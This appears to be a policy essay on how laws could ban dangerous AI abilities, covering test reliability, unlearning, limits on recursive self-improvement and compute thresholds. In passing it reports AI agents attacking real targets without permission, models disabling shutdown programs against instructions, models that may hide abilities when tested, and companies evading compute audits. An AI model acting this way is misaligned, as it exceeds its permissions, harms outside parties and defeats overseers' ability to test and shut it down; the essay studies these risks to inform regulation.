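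One of those incidents happened at AISI, which ran a hacking exercise 122 times on several models with live internet access. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people and organisations without permission, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI later tested Astra in simulations of such a situation, with no real targets within reach. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. If a law banned any model with a rate above 5%, whether Astra was banned would depend on how the examiner phrased the task.

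Tests of resistance to shutdown are similarly sensitive. In *Shutdown resistance in large language models* (2025), researchers at Palisade Research gave models simple problems to solve, then warned them that the computer was about to shut down. Some models disabled the shutdown program so they could finish, in up to 97% of runs under certain instructions. Several did so at least occasionally even when told to allow the shutdown. Rewording the instructions greatly changed the results.

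Any model that can edit files can disable a shutdown program it has access to, so a ban on the ability itself would cover nearly every coding assistant on sale. A ban on models that ever do it would probably have covered several leading models of 2025, and would be difficult to apply to their successors. With enough test runs, an examiner can show that a model does something one time in a thousand, but no number of runs can show that it never will. A workable rule would have to specify a rate, the test conditions and a minimum number of runs, which would make it more like a product-safety standard than an absolute ban.

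### Chance, effort and recognition

Even with an agreed definition, a test can misclassify a system by chance. Suppose a statute bans any system that succeeds on at least half of 20 tasks. A model whose true success rate is 40% should be legal, but if the tasks are equally hard and independent of one another, it has about a 24% chance of succeeding on 10 or more and being banned.

The legislature could protect developers by raising the number to 13:

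| True success rate | Chance of a ban at 10 of 20 | Chance of a ban at 13 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 24% | 2% |
| 50% | 59% | 13% |
| 60% | 87% | 42% |

The higher bar nearly eliminates bans on the weaker model, but a model with a true success rate of 60% would now avoid a ban more often than not. Retesting can make the errors worse if the developer chooses when to stop. Under the original rule, the 60% model has a 13% chance of avoiding a ban on one test, but about a 34% chance of doing so on at least one of three. Adding tasks greatly reduces the errors. With 200 tasks and the same 50% rule, the chance of banning the 40% model falls well below 1%. But for the most serious abilities, long and realistic tasks are expensive, and AISI needed five months to build one Zero Energy.

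Even a test with more tasks will understate a model's abilities if the tester puts in too little effort. In its time-horizon tests, AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per exercise so that it can compare models over time, but it acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest exercises in every attempt under the limit, and solved the sixth in every attempt without it. If a law set a low token limit for its tests, they would therefore miss what a criminal could do with more tokens.

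A model can also change between tests. A later version of Mythos Preview finished AISI's first mock network in six of ten attempts, twice as many as the original. A certificate would have to apply to one exact version with one set of tools, and developers update their models often.

Succeeding at a test proves that a model has an ability, but a model that fails may have it too, because the examiner may have used poor instructions, weak tools or too small a budget, or the model may have held back. A ban that applies only after a model has succeeded will therefore miss some dangerous systems. No test can prove inability, so regulators issuing a licence can at most require that qualified people tried hard to elicit the ability and failed.

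Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which can distort a score in either direction. A model might hide an ability, or it might act recklessly because nothing seems to be at stake. Examiners can make tests more realistic and compare the results with records of ordinary use, but a court would want to know how well a score predicts behaviour in real use, and nobody can yet say with much precision.

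### Removing an ability

A ban would cost much less if developers could remove the forbidden ability from a model and still sell the rest. They could either keep certain texts out of the training data or alter the model after training, a method called unlearning.

Researchers at the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, AISI and elsewhere tested the first approach in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents about dangerous biology, then had a small model decide which of those to remove. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining documents. The filtering added less than 1% to the compute. On questions related to biological threats, the filtered models did about as badly as random guessing, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

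The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge through further training. Filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of the forbidden material, more than ten times as much as earlier methods could withstand. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain. But when the researchers gave a filtered model the missing information, as a search engine might, the model could use it, because filtering had removed facts but not the ability to reason about them. The models were also small, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology, which no filter could remove without making the model useless to doctors.

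Later work suggests that filtering could be more precise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered models were about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute, and filtering had a greater effect on larger models. This result is encouraging for regulators, but the largest models tested were far smaller than any a ban would target.

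Unlearning would be more useful to a government that discovered an ability after training, as Sanders and Casar's agency might, but so far it has worked less well. Nathaniel Li, Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced a leading method in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). They trained a model to scramble its internal activity when it read hazardous text, but not otherwise. The model's score on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology fell from 64% to 31% (guessing would give 25%), while its score on a general knowledge test fell by about one point.

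Models can retain much of the knowledge that unlearning seems to remove. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Jakub Łucki and colleagues showed that retraining such a model on as few as ten unrelated examples brought back most of what it had apparently forgotten. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained models on some of the supposedly deleted facts, and the models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the others. A low test score therefore doesn't prove that an ability has been removed, and examiners should at least try to restore it before they certify that it is gone.

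Filtering suits weapons knowledge because much of it consists of specialised facts that most people never need. Skill at attacking software is much harder to separate because it tends to come with general ability. This happened with Mythos Preview and, Anthropic thinks, probably with Claude Sonnet 5. Even if a developer deleted every hacking manual from the training data, a model that understood programs thoroughly would still find their flaws. Removing that understanding would make the model much less useful to programmers.

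Defenders would also lose a way to check which suspected flaws an attacker could exploit. A security team with a list of 500 suspected flaws needs to know this before deciding which to repair first. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, announced in November 2026, describes a model the company trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws and develop repairs for security researchers, within limits the researchers set. A version that could write repairs but not confirm flaws would also leave the team less sure that a repair had worked.

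Attackers wouldn't necessarily lose as much. AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If Britain and the United States ordered their companies to remove these abilities, a criminal could within months download a model with similar ones from a developer outside their reach, while a law-abiding hospital could not use such a model to check its own systems. Licensing defenders would avoid that imbalance, as would an international ban that also covered open-weight models, but the abilities would still exist under either approach.

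## Could a ban target AI that builds better AI?

Automating AI research is the one ability on the advisers' lists that could produce all the others. A model that is good at it might help build a successor with expertise in viruses or power grids, even if it has none itself. This is the main reason campaigners, some legislators and many employees of AI companies want to limit automated AI research first.

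### How AI could speed up its own development

Building a better model takes many rounds of experiments. A researcher thinks of a change, such as a new way of choosing training data, then writes the code, tests the change on a small model and uses the result to decide what to try next. The changes that work go into a full training run, which produces the next model. If AI does some of this work, a better model can do more of it or do it faster, and the model after that may arrive sooner. People call this loop recursive self-improvement (RSI).

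The loop won't necessarily speed up, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Suppose the first new model takes six months and each one after it needs 20% more work than the last. If each model makes research 50% faster, the next one takes 1.2 ÷ 1.5 = 0.8 times as long, and the waits shrink from 6 months to 4.8, 3.8 and 3.1. If each model makes research only 10% faster, the waits grow to 6.5, 7.1 and 7.8 months. Chips also limit the pace, since even a better researcher needs them for experiments and training runs.

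AI can also help with research without replacing the researchers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, describes engineers who direct and review code that they no longer type. By then, the company's AI, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its software, according to Tom's Hardware. This is still assistance, because a person sets the goal and judges the result. AI would replace researchers if it picked the questions, ran the experiments and started the next training run by itself. According to Anthropic, AI led 26% of its research and development in August, which suggests that the company was some way from that point but moving towards it quickly.

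Measures of output can exaggerate how much AI speeds up AI development. Anthropic's typical engineer was producing about eight times as much code as before, but the company considers that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported. Faster training code directly helps to build the next model, but a 52-fold gain on one test program doesn't mean that Anthropic trains its models 52 times faster.

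### Who wants to limit it

In its June report, Anthropic also warned that "rare occurrences of misalignment present in today's models could compound" as models build their successors, until people lose control of them. It thought that slowing down would probably be good if there were an effective way to do it, but that this would require several leading developers in several countries to take part. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Gordon Goldstein, a fellow there, reads this as a call for arms control. Anthropic would pause only if its closest rivals verifiably did the same, since it thought that stopping alone would just change who was ahead.

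Goldstein supports the warning and thinks Anthropic understated the danger. He predicts that the time between innovations will shrink from months to "literally seconds", but Anthropic's figures don't support that. A system that rewrites its own code in seconds still has to wait for experiments to finish, and a full training run takes weeks or months. The case for a limit doesn't depend on such speeds. The AI Security Institute took five months to build its hardest hacking test, so even doubling the pace of innovation would make it much harder for examiners to keep up.

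In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of the leading companies made a similar request in an open letter. The letter, quoted in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means choosing how fast AI improves, without necessarily halting it. Leicht (2026) objects in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows how to implement the idea, and that politicians may turn to a flawed version if its supporters don't work out a better one first.

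A limit on AI research would also affect fewer people than the other bans, because only a few companies use AI to build frontier models. No company would have to withdraw a product, so hospitals, programmers and security teams could keep the models they have, though they would lose future improvements.

Several proposals followed in the autumn of 2026. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wanted countries to press companies to limit RSI immediately and keep it limited until research had made it safe, according to Brakel. On 24 September, civil-society groups published the statement *As countries come together on AI, we urge limiting recursive self-improvement*. Days later, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, announced a Human Control Over AI Act. It would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, and would add criminal penalties, as Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational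 extinction risk'*. On 7 December, a California state senator introduced bills that include a temporary moratorium, according to KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

Greg Casar, the co-sponsor of the Sanders bill, posted "Ban RSI" on X in early November. He then said on a podcast that a "skinny bill", limited to RSI, would be a priority in the new Congress and might even win Republican votes, Reason reported. The limit would last until people had better control of the situation.

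These proposals are all pauses, but they would end at very different times. Congress could write Khanna's federal safeguards within months. Türk's condition depends on a scientific result that may take decades or never come. Casar's "better control" could mean either safeguards or a scientific result, so whoever judged whether it had been met would in effect decide how long the ban lasted.

The definition of recursive self-improvement is also unsettled. When the podcast's hosts asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to his larger bill with Sanders, which mentions the term once and doesn't define it. The first of that bill's "precursor" traits is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Reason notes that the sponsors' press release describes today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI", which would put them in violation immediately.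 A narrower bill with the same wording would also cover today's models.

### Is the loop already running?

The best evidence comes from METR. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

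The estimate rests largely on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from other developers | 1.4 times |

METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought that other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the researchers also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

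Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying it could help competitors. METR takes no payment from the companies, so its judgment deserves more weight than Anthropic's. But a court could not convict anyone on redacted evidence, and a regulator would need the right to see the unredacted evidence.

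A regulator would also need access to unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise a steady pace. The acceleration is clear only when the company's internal models are plotted alongside them.

### Time horizons

METR's other main measure is the time horizon, which the AI Security Institute also uses for its hacking exercises. METR's researchers test models on a large set of mostly software tasks and fit a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time human experts need. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Task length is the time an expert would need, so a model with a four-hour horizon may finish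 a four-hour task in minutes.

The best public models' horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the doubling time was about 3.6 months, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A year contains 12 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 3.3 doublings, so at that rate:

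After one year: 2^3.3 ≈ 10 times as long

After two years: 2^6.7 ≈ 100 times as long

Suppose that in December 2026 a legislator drafted a ban on models with a horizon above 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, ten times the best public result. If Congress took a year to pass the bill and gave companies another year to comply, models would reach the limit about when the president signed it. By the time the ban took effect, the best models would have a horizon of around 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work, and the ban would cover systems that businesses had used for a year. If the doubling time were twice as long, models would reach the limit about when the ban took effect.

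In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons were much less certain, and a consistent error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. At the current pace, that would shift the date on which a model crosses a limit by only about four months, so the warning to legislators still holds, but an error that large would matter a great deal to a developer charged with crossing the limit.

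A tenfold increase in the length of tasks an AI can complete doesn't always mean the same gain in ability either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

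AI systems also do much better on tests than in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at a success rate of 80%, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI recorded in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Real tasks are messier, with unclear goals and nobody to mark the answer. If Naam is right, a limit based on a benchmark would stop systems still far from running a laboratory. METR's tests of judgment partly support him. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

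Research on new training methods may need less of that kind of judgment. An experiment gives quick feedback about whether an idea works, but only an experienced person can tell whether a new test is worth having. Models may therefore take over the search for better training methods while people still decide what to search for. That would speed up the loop considerably, and a company could still truthfully say that humans set its research agenda.

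### Limiting AI's share of the work or its speed

A law could set a maximum share of research for AI to do, or a maximum speed-up. Here is how one company, Anthropic, would have fared in 2026 under some possible limits:

| What the law measures | Anthropic's figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of new code | More than 80% | Illegal if the limit is 50% |
| Share of research that AI leads | 26% | Legal if the limit is 50% |
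| Speed of overall progress | About 1.9 times the earlier rate | Disputed if the limit is 2 times |
| Staff's own estimate of their speed-up | About 12 times | Illegal if the limit is 2 times |

A limit on AI's share of code would ban the normal working practice of every leading laboratory, whether or not any of them had lost control. A limit on the share of research that AI leads would better separate AI that assists people from AI that replaces them. But someone would have to decide who "led" a project in which, for example, a person wrote two sentences and an AI did three weeks of work. A company could also lower the percentage by hiring people for routine jobs, without changing what its AI does.

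Speed-up is closer to the danger, since the worry is that AI will improve faster than people can supervise it. The trouble is that a twofold speed-up of progress and a twofold speed-up of staff are very different things. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out why. Progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, researchers must find better methods perhaps two to three times as fast to double the whole. Finding them takes both labour and experiments. In her simple model the two matter equally:

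speed of discovery = √(labour × compute for experiments)

If compute stays the same, discovering methods twice as fast takes four times the labour, and three times as fast takes nine. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its Anthropic study, allows for ideas getting harder to find and estimates about ten times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report. A statute whose only threshold was "doubles the speed of AI research" could therefore set its limit far below or far above what its drafters intended.

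Staff estimates would make poor evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and judged that the report's employee survey revealed little about the risk, because of the small sample, the wording of the questions and people's difficulty in judging their own speed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold speed-up more exactly, as one where the company would be equally happy with its AI or with no AI and employees who did four hours of work in every hour. This is a good definition, but inspectors cannot observe the hypothetical company with faster employees and no AI.

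Anthropic has run into this problem with its own rules. Its safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which it meets when overall progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's private estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Under a criminal law with a limit of two, a difference of 0.03 could have decided the case, even though the uncertainty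 in the measurement was much larger.

### Requiring human approval

A third option is to ban AI from improving AI without a person's approval, as the scientists who met in Beijing proposed. Developers could easily understand this rule in advance, and an inspector could check for a signed approval of each training run. Because the rule regulates conduct, it would leave today's models legal while covering what people fear most, AI improving AI with no human involved.

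A law requiring human approval of every change would still allow AI to improve AI in a loop where people approve everything and understand little of it. If AI agents proposed 2,000 changes a day to a company's training software, ten reviewers working eight hours each would have less than two and a half minutes per change. The law could instead require approval only for larger steps, such as starting a big training run or giving a new model control of research, and specify what the reviewer must examine. Those reviews could be more thorough, but many small changes between them could add up to a very different system.

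### Capping the compute for research

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen propose capping the share of a company's compute that can go to making AI more capable. Each company would log all the work its chips do and sort it by whether it makes AI more capable. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In their illustration, the share going to improving capabilities falls from 64% to 19%, and most of the freed compute goes to serving customers.

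The cap would apply whether a person or an AI ran the experiment, so no one would have to decide which led the work. It would also limit an input that the loop needs no matter how good the AI becomes. In their blog version, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway form of the loop, by a year. They think this is most likely too little to prevent AI from taking control, and would use the year to arrange something more lasting.

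The cap's weak point is that it requires sorting capabilities research from other work, and Dean and Larsen admit that capabilities research is hard to define crisply. A company could misclassify projects, perhaps without meaning to, or have an outside firm do the research on other chips. A percentage cap also allows more research as the company grows. If a company doubles its chips, a 15% cap allows as many experiments as a 30% cap did before. And if AI gets better at choosing experiments, each hour of permitted compute will produce more progress. A regulator could respond by lowering the cap every few months or by setting it as an absolute amount.

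Other proposals would restrict which models may do the research. A lag would let a company use only models that were at least, say, six months old, and a freeze would rule out models above a chosen level of ability. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge a compute cap about as good as a lag or slightly better, but would ideally have both, because a cap works immediately and a lag has more effect in the long run. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, would let companies use only models they have released to the public. That rule is very clear, and outsiders could test the models doing the research. But it would also give companies a reason to release dangerous models early, and Brinton accepts that it would not slow progress enough by itself.

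Enforcing any of these rules requires a way to see what a company's chips are doing. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) points out that a company could obey a lag on the computers auditors watch while breaking it on others.

### Would a ban stop safety research too?

AI can also help researchers find flaws in models, build tests and study how models work inside. If a ban stopped this, people would have to make AI safe without that help, and Türk's condition for lifting the limit would take longer to meet. A country that obeyed the ban could fall behind one that ignored it, in both AI safety and AI capability.

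Whether a ban would also stop safety research depends on its form. A model that can automate research into more capable AI can almost certainly automate much safety research too, because both involve writing code, running experiments and interpreting results. A ban on possessing any model with "the capacity" to automate AI research, as in the Sanders and Casar bill, would therefore stop both. Limits on conduct or compute can treat the two differently. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, research that does not improve capabilities, which includes safety work, grows from 4% of the company's compute to 11%. A cap alone wouldn't guarantee this, since the company could use all the freed compute to serve paying customers, but a law could reserve some of it for safety.

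Companies would be tempted to abuse the exemption because some work improves both safety and the product, such as a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities against the cap, even if it also improves safety. This would close the loophole but would also restrict some of the most useful safety research, which companies now have a commercial reason to fund.

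Supporters of a limit can also reply that automated safety research is only as trustworthy as the AI that does it. If nobody can ensure that a model acts as intended, it might overlook or hide faults in its successor, and the people relying on its work might not notice. This is a good reason to check the results carefully, but not to forbid the research. People can verify some findings without trusting the AI that produced them, for example by rerunning an attack it found against a safeguard. An AI's assurance that its successor had no hidden faults would be much harder to check.

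## Can computing power stand in for capability?

A developer has to know before its model exists whether it needs permission, and lawmakers have usually made that depend on training compute. Warner and Gladstone AI went further and proposed limits on compute itself. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that engineers have fairly authoritative ways to measure compute, that developers can estimate it in advance, and that whoever runs or monitors a data centre may be able to check the figure. Models trained with more compute have also generally scored higher on benchmarks, so Epoch AI calls compute a useful proxy for what a model can do.

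### From model size to chips

A rule of thumb gives the compute for pre-training from the number of parameters and the number of tokens the model reads:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

To predict a token, the computer uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly four more. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

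6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is above a threshold of 10^25 and below one of 10^26. The example is close to Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward training compute. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A drafter who counted every parameter would get a figure 18 times as high and wrongly place the model above the EU's threshold.

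Compute also translates into hardware. Suppose that a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, after allowing for the time it spends waiting for data. Ten thousand of them do 4 × 10^18, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 290 days

Training takes about 29 days with 100,000 chips. Even the smaller cluster costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so nobody trains a model of this size by accident, and few organisations can do it.

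### Thresholds in law

| Law or proposal | Threshold in FLOP | What crossing it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | A presumption of systemic risk, with duties to notify, test, report incidents and secure the model | In force |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
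| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Published reports on each new model; a published safety framework if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Duties similar to California's | Enacted |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | 10^25 | Safety rules for frontier systems | Draft, October 2026 |
| California's SB 27 | 10^25, for companies that spend over $1 billion a year on frontier research | Limits on using compute and new models for AI research | Introduced in December 2026 |

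None of the laws bans training a model above its threshold. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, SB 53 requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It does not set a safety standard. The National Law Review notes that the duties apply to anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to.

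*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) credits California's SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes all three states' laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to a prohibition. It would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law.

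SB 27 would restrict conduct more than any of these. It combines a cap on research compute with a lag, during which a company could test and sell a new model but not use it to automate AI research (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Analyzing SB 27*, 2026). A company could still legally train a model of any size within that cap.

Nobody can say exactly how many models exceed each threshold, because most leading developers keep their training compute secret. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25, and only a handful appeared to have passed 10^26. It looked for candidates partly by checking which models scored at least as well as the weakest model known to exceed the threshold. The count therefore relies partly on the same assumption as the thresholds, that compute and ability are linked.

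Both totals must be higher now, since leading models use roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26.

### How fast a threshold goes out of date

A fixed compute threshold weakens as researchers find ways to get the same capability from less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.

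*The Price of Progress* (2025) reaches a similar figure using price data. The price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen five- to tenfold a year. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition, the paper attributes about a threefold yearly gain to better algorithms. This is indirect evidence about training, because it comes from the cost of using models. Still, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026) compares three estimates that all imply a halving time of six to eight months.

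Two other estimates of how fast efficiency improves are far apart. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* uses a slower historical rate, with efficiency doubling every 16 months. The faster estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. For each level of ability that a model has already reached, the paper tracks the least compute that any later model needed to match it.

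| Estimate | Fall in the compute needed | Time until 10^25 FLOP does the work of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason Foundation | Half every 16 months | About 53 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Half every 8 months | About 27 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | To a third every year | About 25 months |
| MIRI | To between a 16th and a 60th every year | About 7 to 10 months |

MIRI's figure depends heavily on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers probably used far more compute than they needed. Later models could match them with much less, which makes progress look faster than it is at the frontier. But the speed at which later models catch up is partly the right thing to measure for a ban, because a legislator wants to know how soon someone could reproduce a forbidden ability with a legal amount of compute.

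If Congress banned training above 10^26 FLOP today and algorithmic efficiency kept improving threefold a year, a company could legally match a current 10^27 FLOP model in about two years. The ban would delay that level of capability at most companies, but would prevent it permanently only if algorithms stopped improving.

The evidence from 2026 is consistent with this, though much of it doesn't isolate training compute. Small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, and leading open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber ability by only months. Lifland and colleagues think a new model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can probably already beat larger models released several months earlier. This is their judgment rather than a test result. They favour strict limits and advised one of SB 27's co-sponsors.

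### Ability that training compute misses

Developers can get a strong model without a large training run of their own. In distillation, a strong model answers many questions and the developer trains a smaller model on the answers. The smaller model needs much less compute because somebody else has already trained the stronger one. Developers can also fine-tune a finished model, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

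Legislators have closed some of these gaps. SB 53 counts compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. The EU counts compute used to generate artificial training data. New York's original bill covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation compute cost more than $5 million. But a company that distils a rival's model from ordinary customer access may not know how much compute the rival used, so it could exceed such a threshold without being able to tell.

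Reinforcement learning causes a different problem, because it can make a model more capable than one trained with more compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had put more effort into post-training a smaller model. A compute limit set between the two would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5. The reversal may have been temporary, since developers now spend heavily on reinforcement learning too, and Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-5.

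The hardest gap to close is compute used at run time. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or try a problem many times. Suppose a model produces a working attack on 20% of its attempts, each attempt is independent, and the attacker can check which ones work. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is:

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) suggests that repeated attempts and longer reasoning might let a model trained with 10^24 FLOP do, without any more training, what would otherwise take a model trained with 10^26. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but the laws and proposals that Ansari compares all ignore compute used at run time.

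Legislators could not easily fix this by adding run-time compute to the total. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token. If the 400-billion-parameter model worked through 100 million tokens, the limit that the AI Security Institute set for each hacking attempt, it would need:

2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^8 = 8 × 10^19 FLOP

One chip at the speed assumed above does that much computation in a little over two days. A threshold low enough to cover this attack would also cover a vast amount of ordinary business use, and the attacker would not need a data centre large enough to be noticed.

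Compute is also a poor guide to which abilities a model has. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that training on different kinds of data, such as text, images or protein sequences, takes very different amounts of compute. That is why the US order had a separate, much lower threshold for biological models. Even leading general models rank differently by subject. On Epoch AI's indexes, GPT-6 Astra has the highest score in mathematics but trails Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167.

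### Raising, lowering or dropping the threshold

Thresholds can serve two conflicting purposes. A law meant to supervise the few most advanced systems should raise its threshold as companies train larger models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) supports raising the 10^26 threshold in this way, which would keep the burden on a few companies that each train such a model once or twice a year. A legislature could automate the increase by covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the computing power used in the largest training run so far. GovAI expects that rule to cover about 14 to 16 models a year until 2028, while the number above any fixed threshold grows quickly.

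If a law is meant to keep a particular ability out of reach, its compute threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which supports compute thresholds for a pause, says regulators should be able to revise them quickly for this reason. If efficiency triples every year, a limit of 10^26 would have to drop to about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. A thousand chips could do a training run of that last size in about 107 days. Many companies and some universities could afford that many chips, so the regulator would have far more places to watch, and compute would lose the advantage of being hard to hide.

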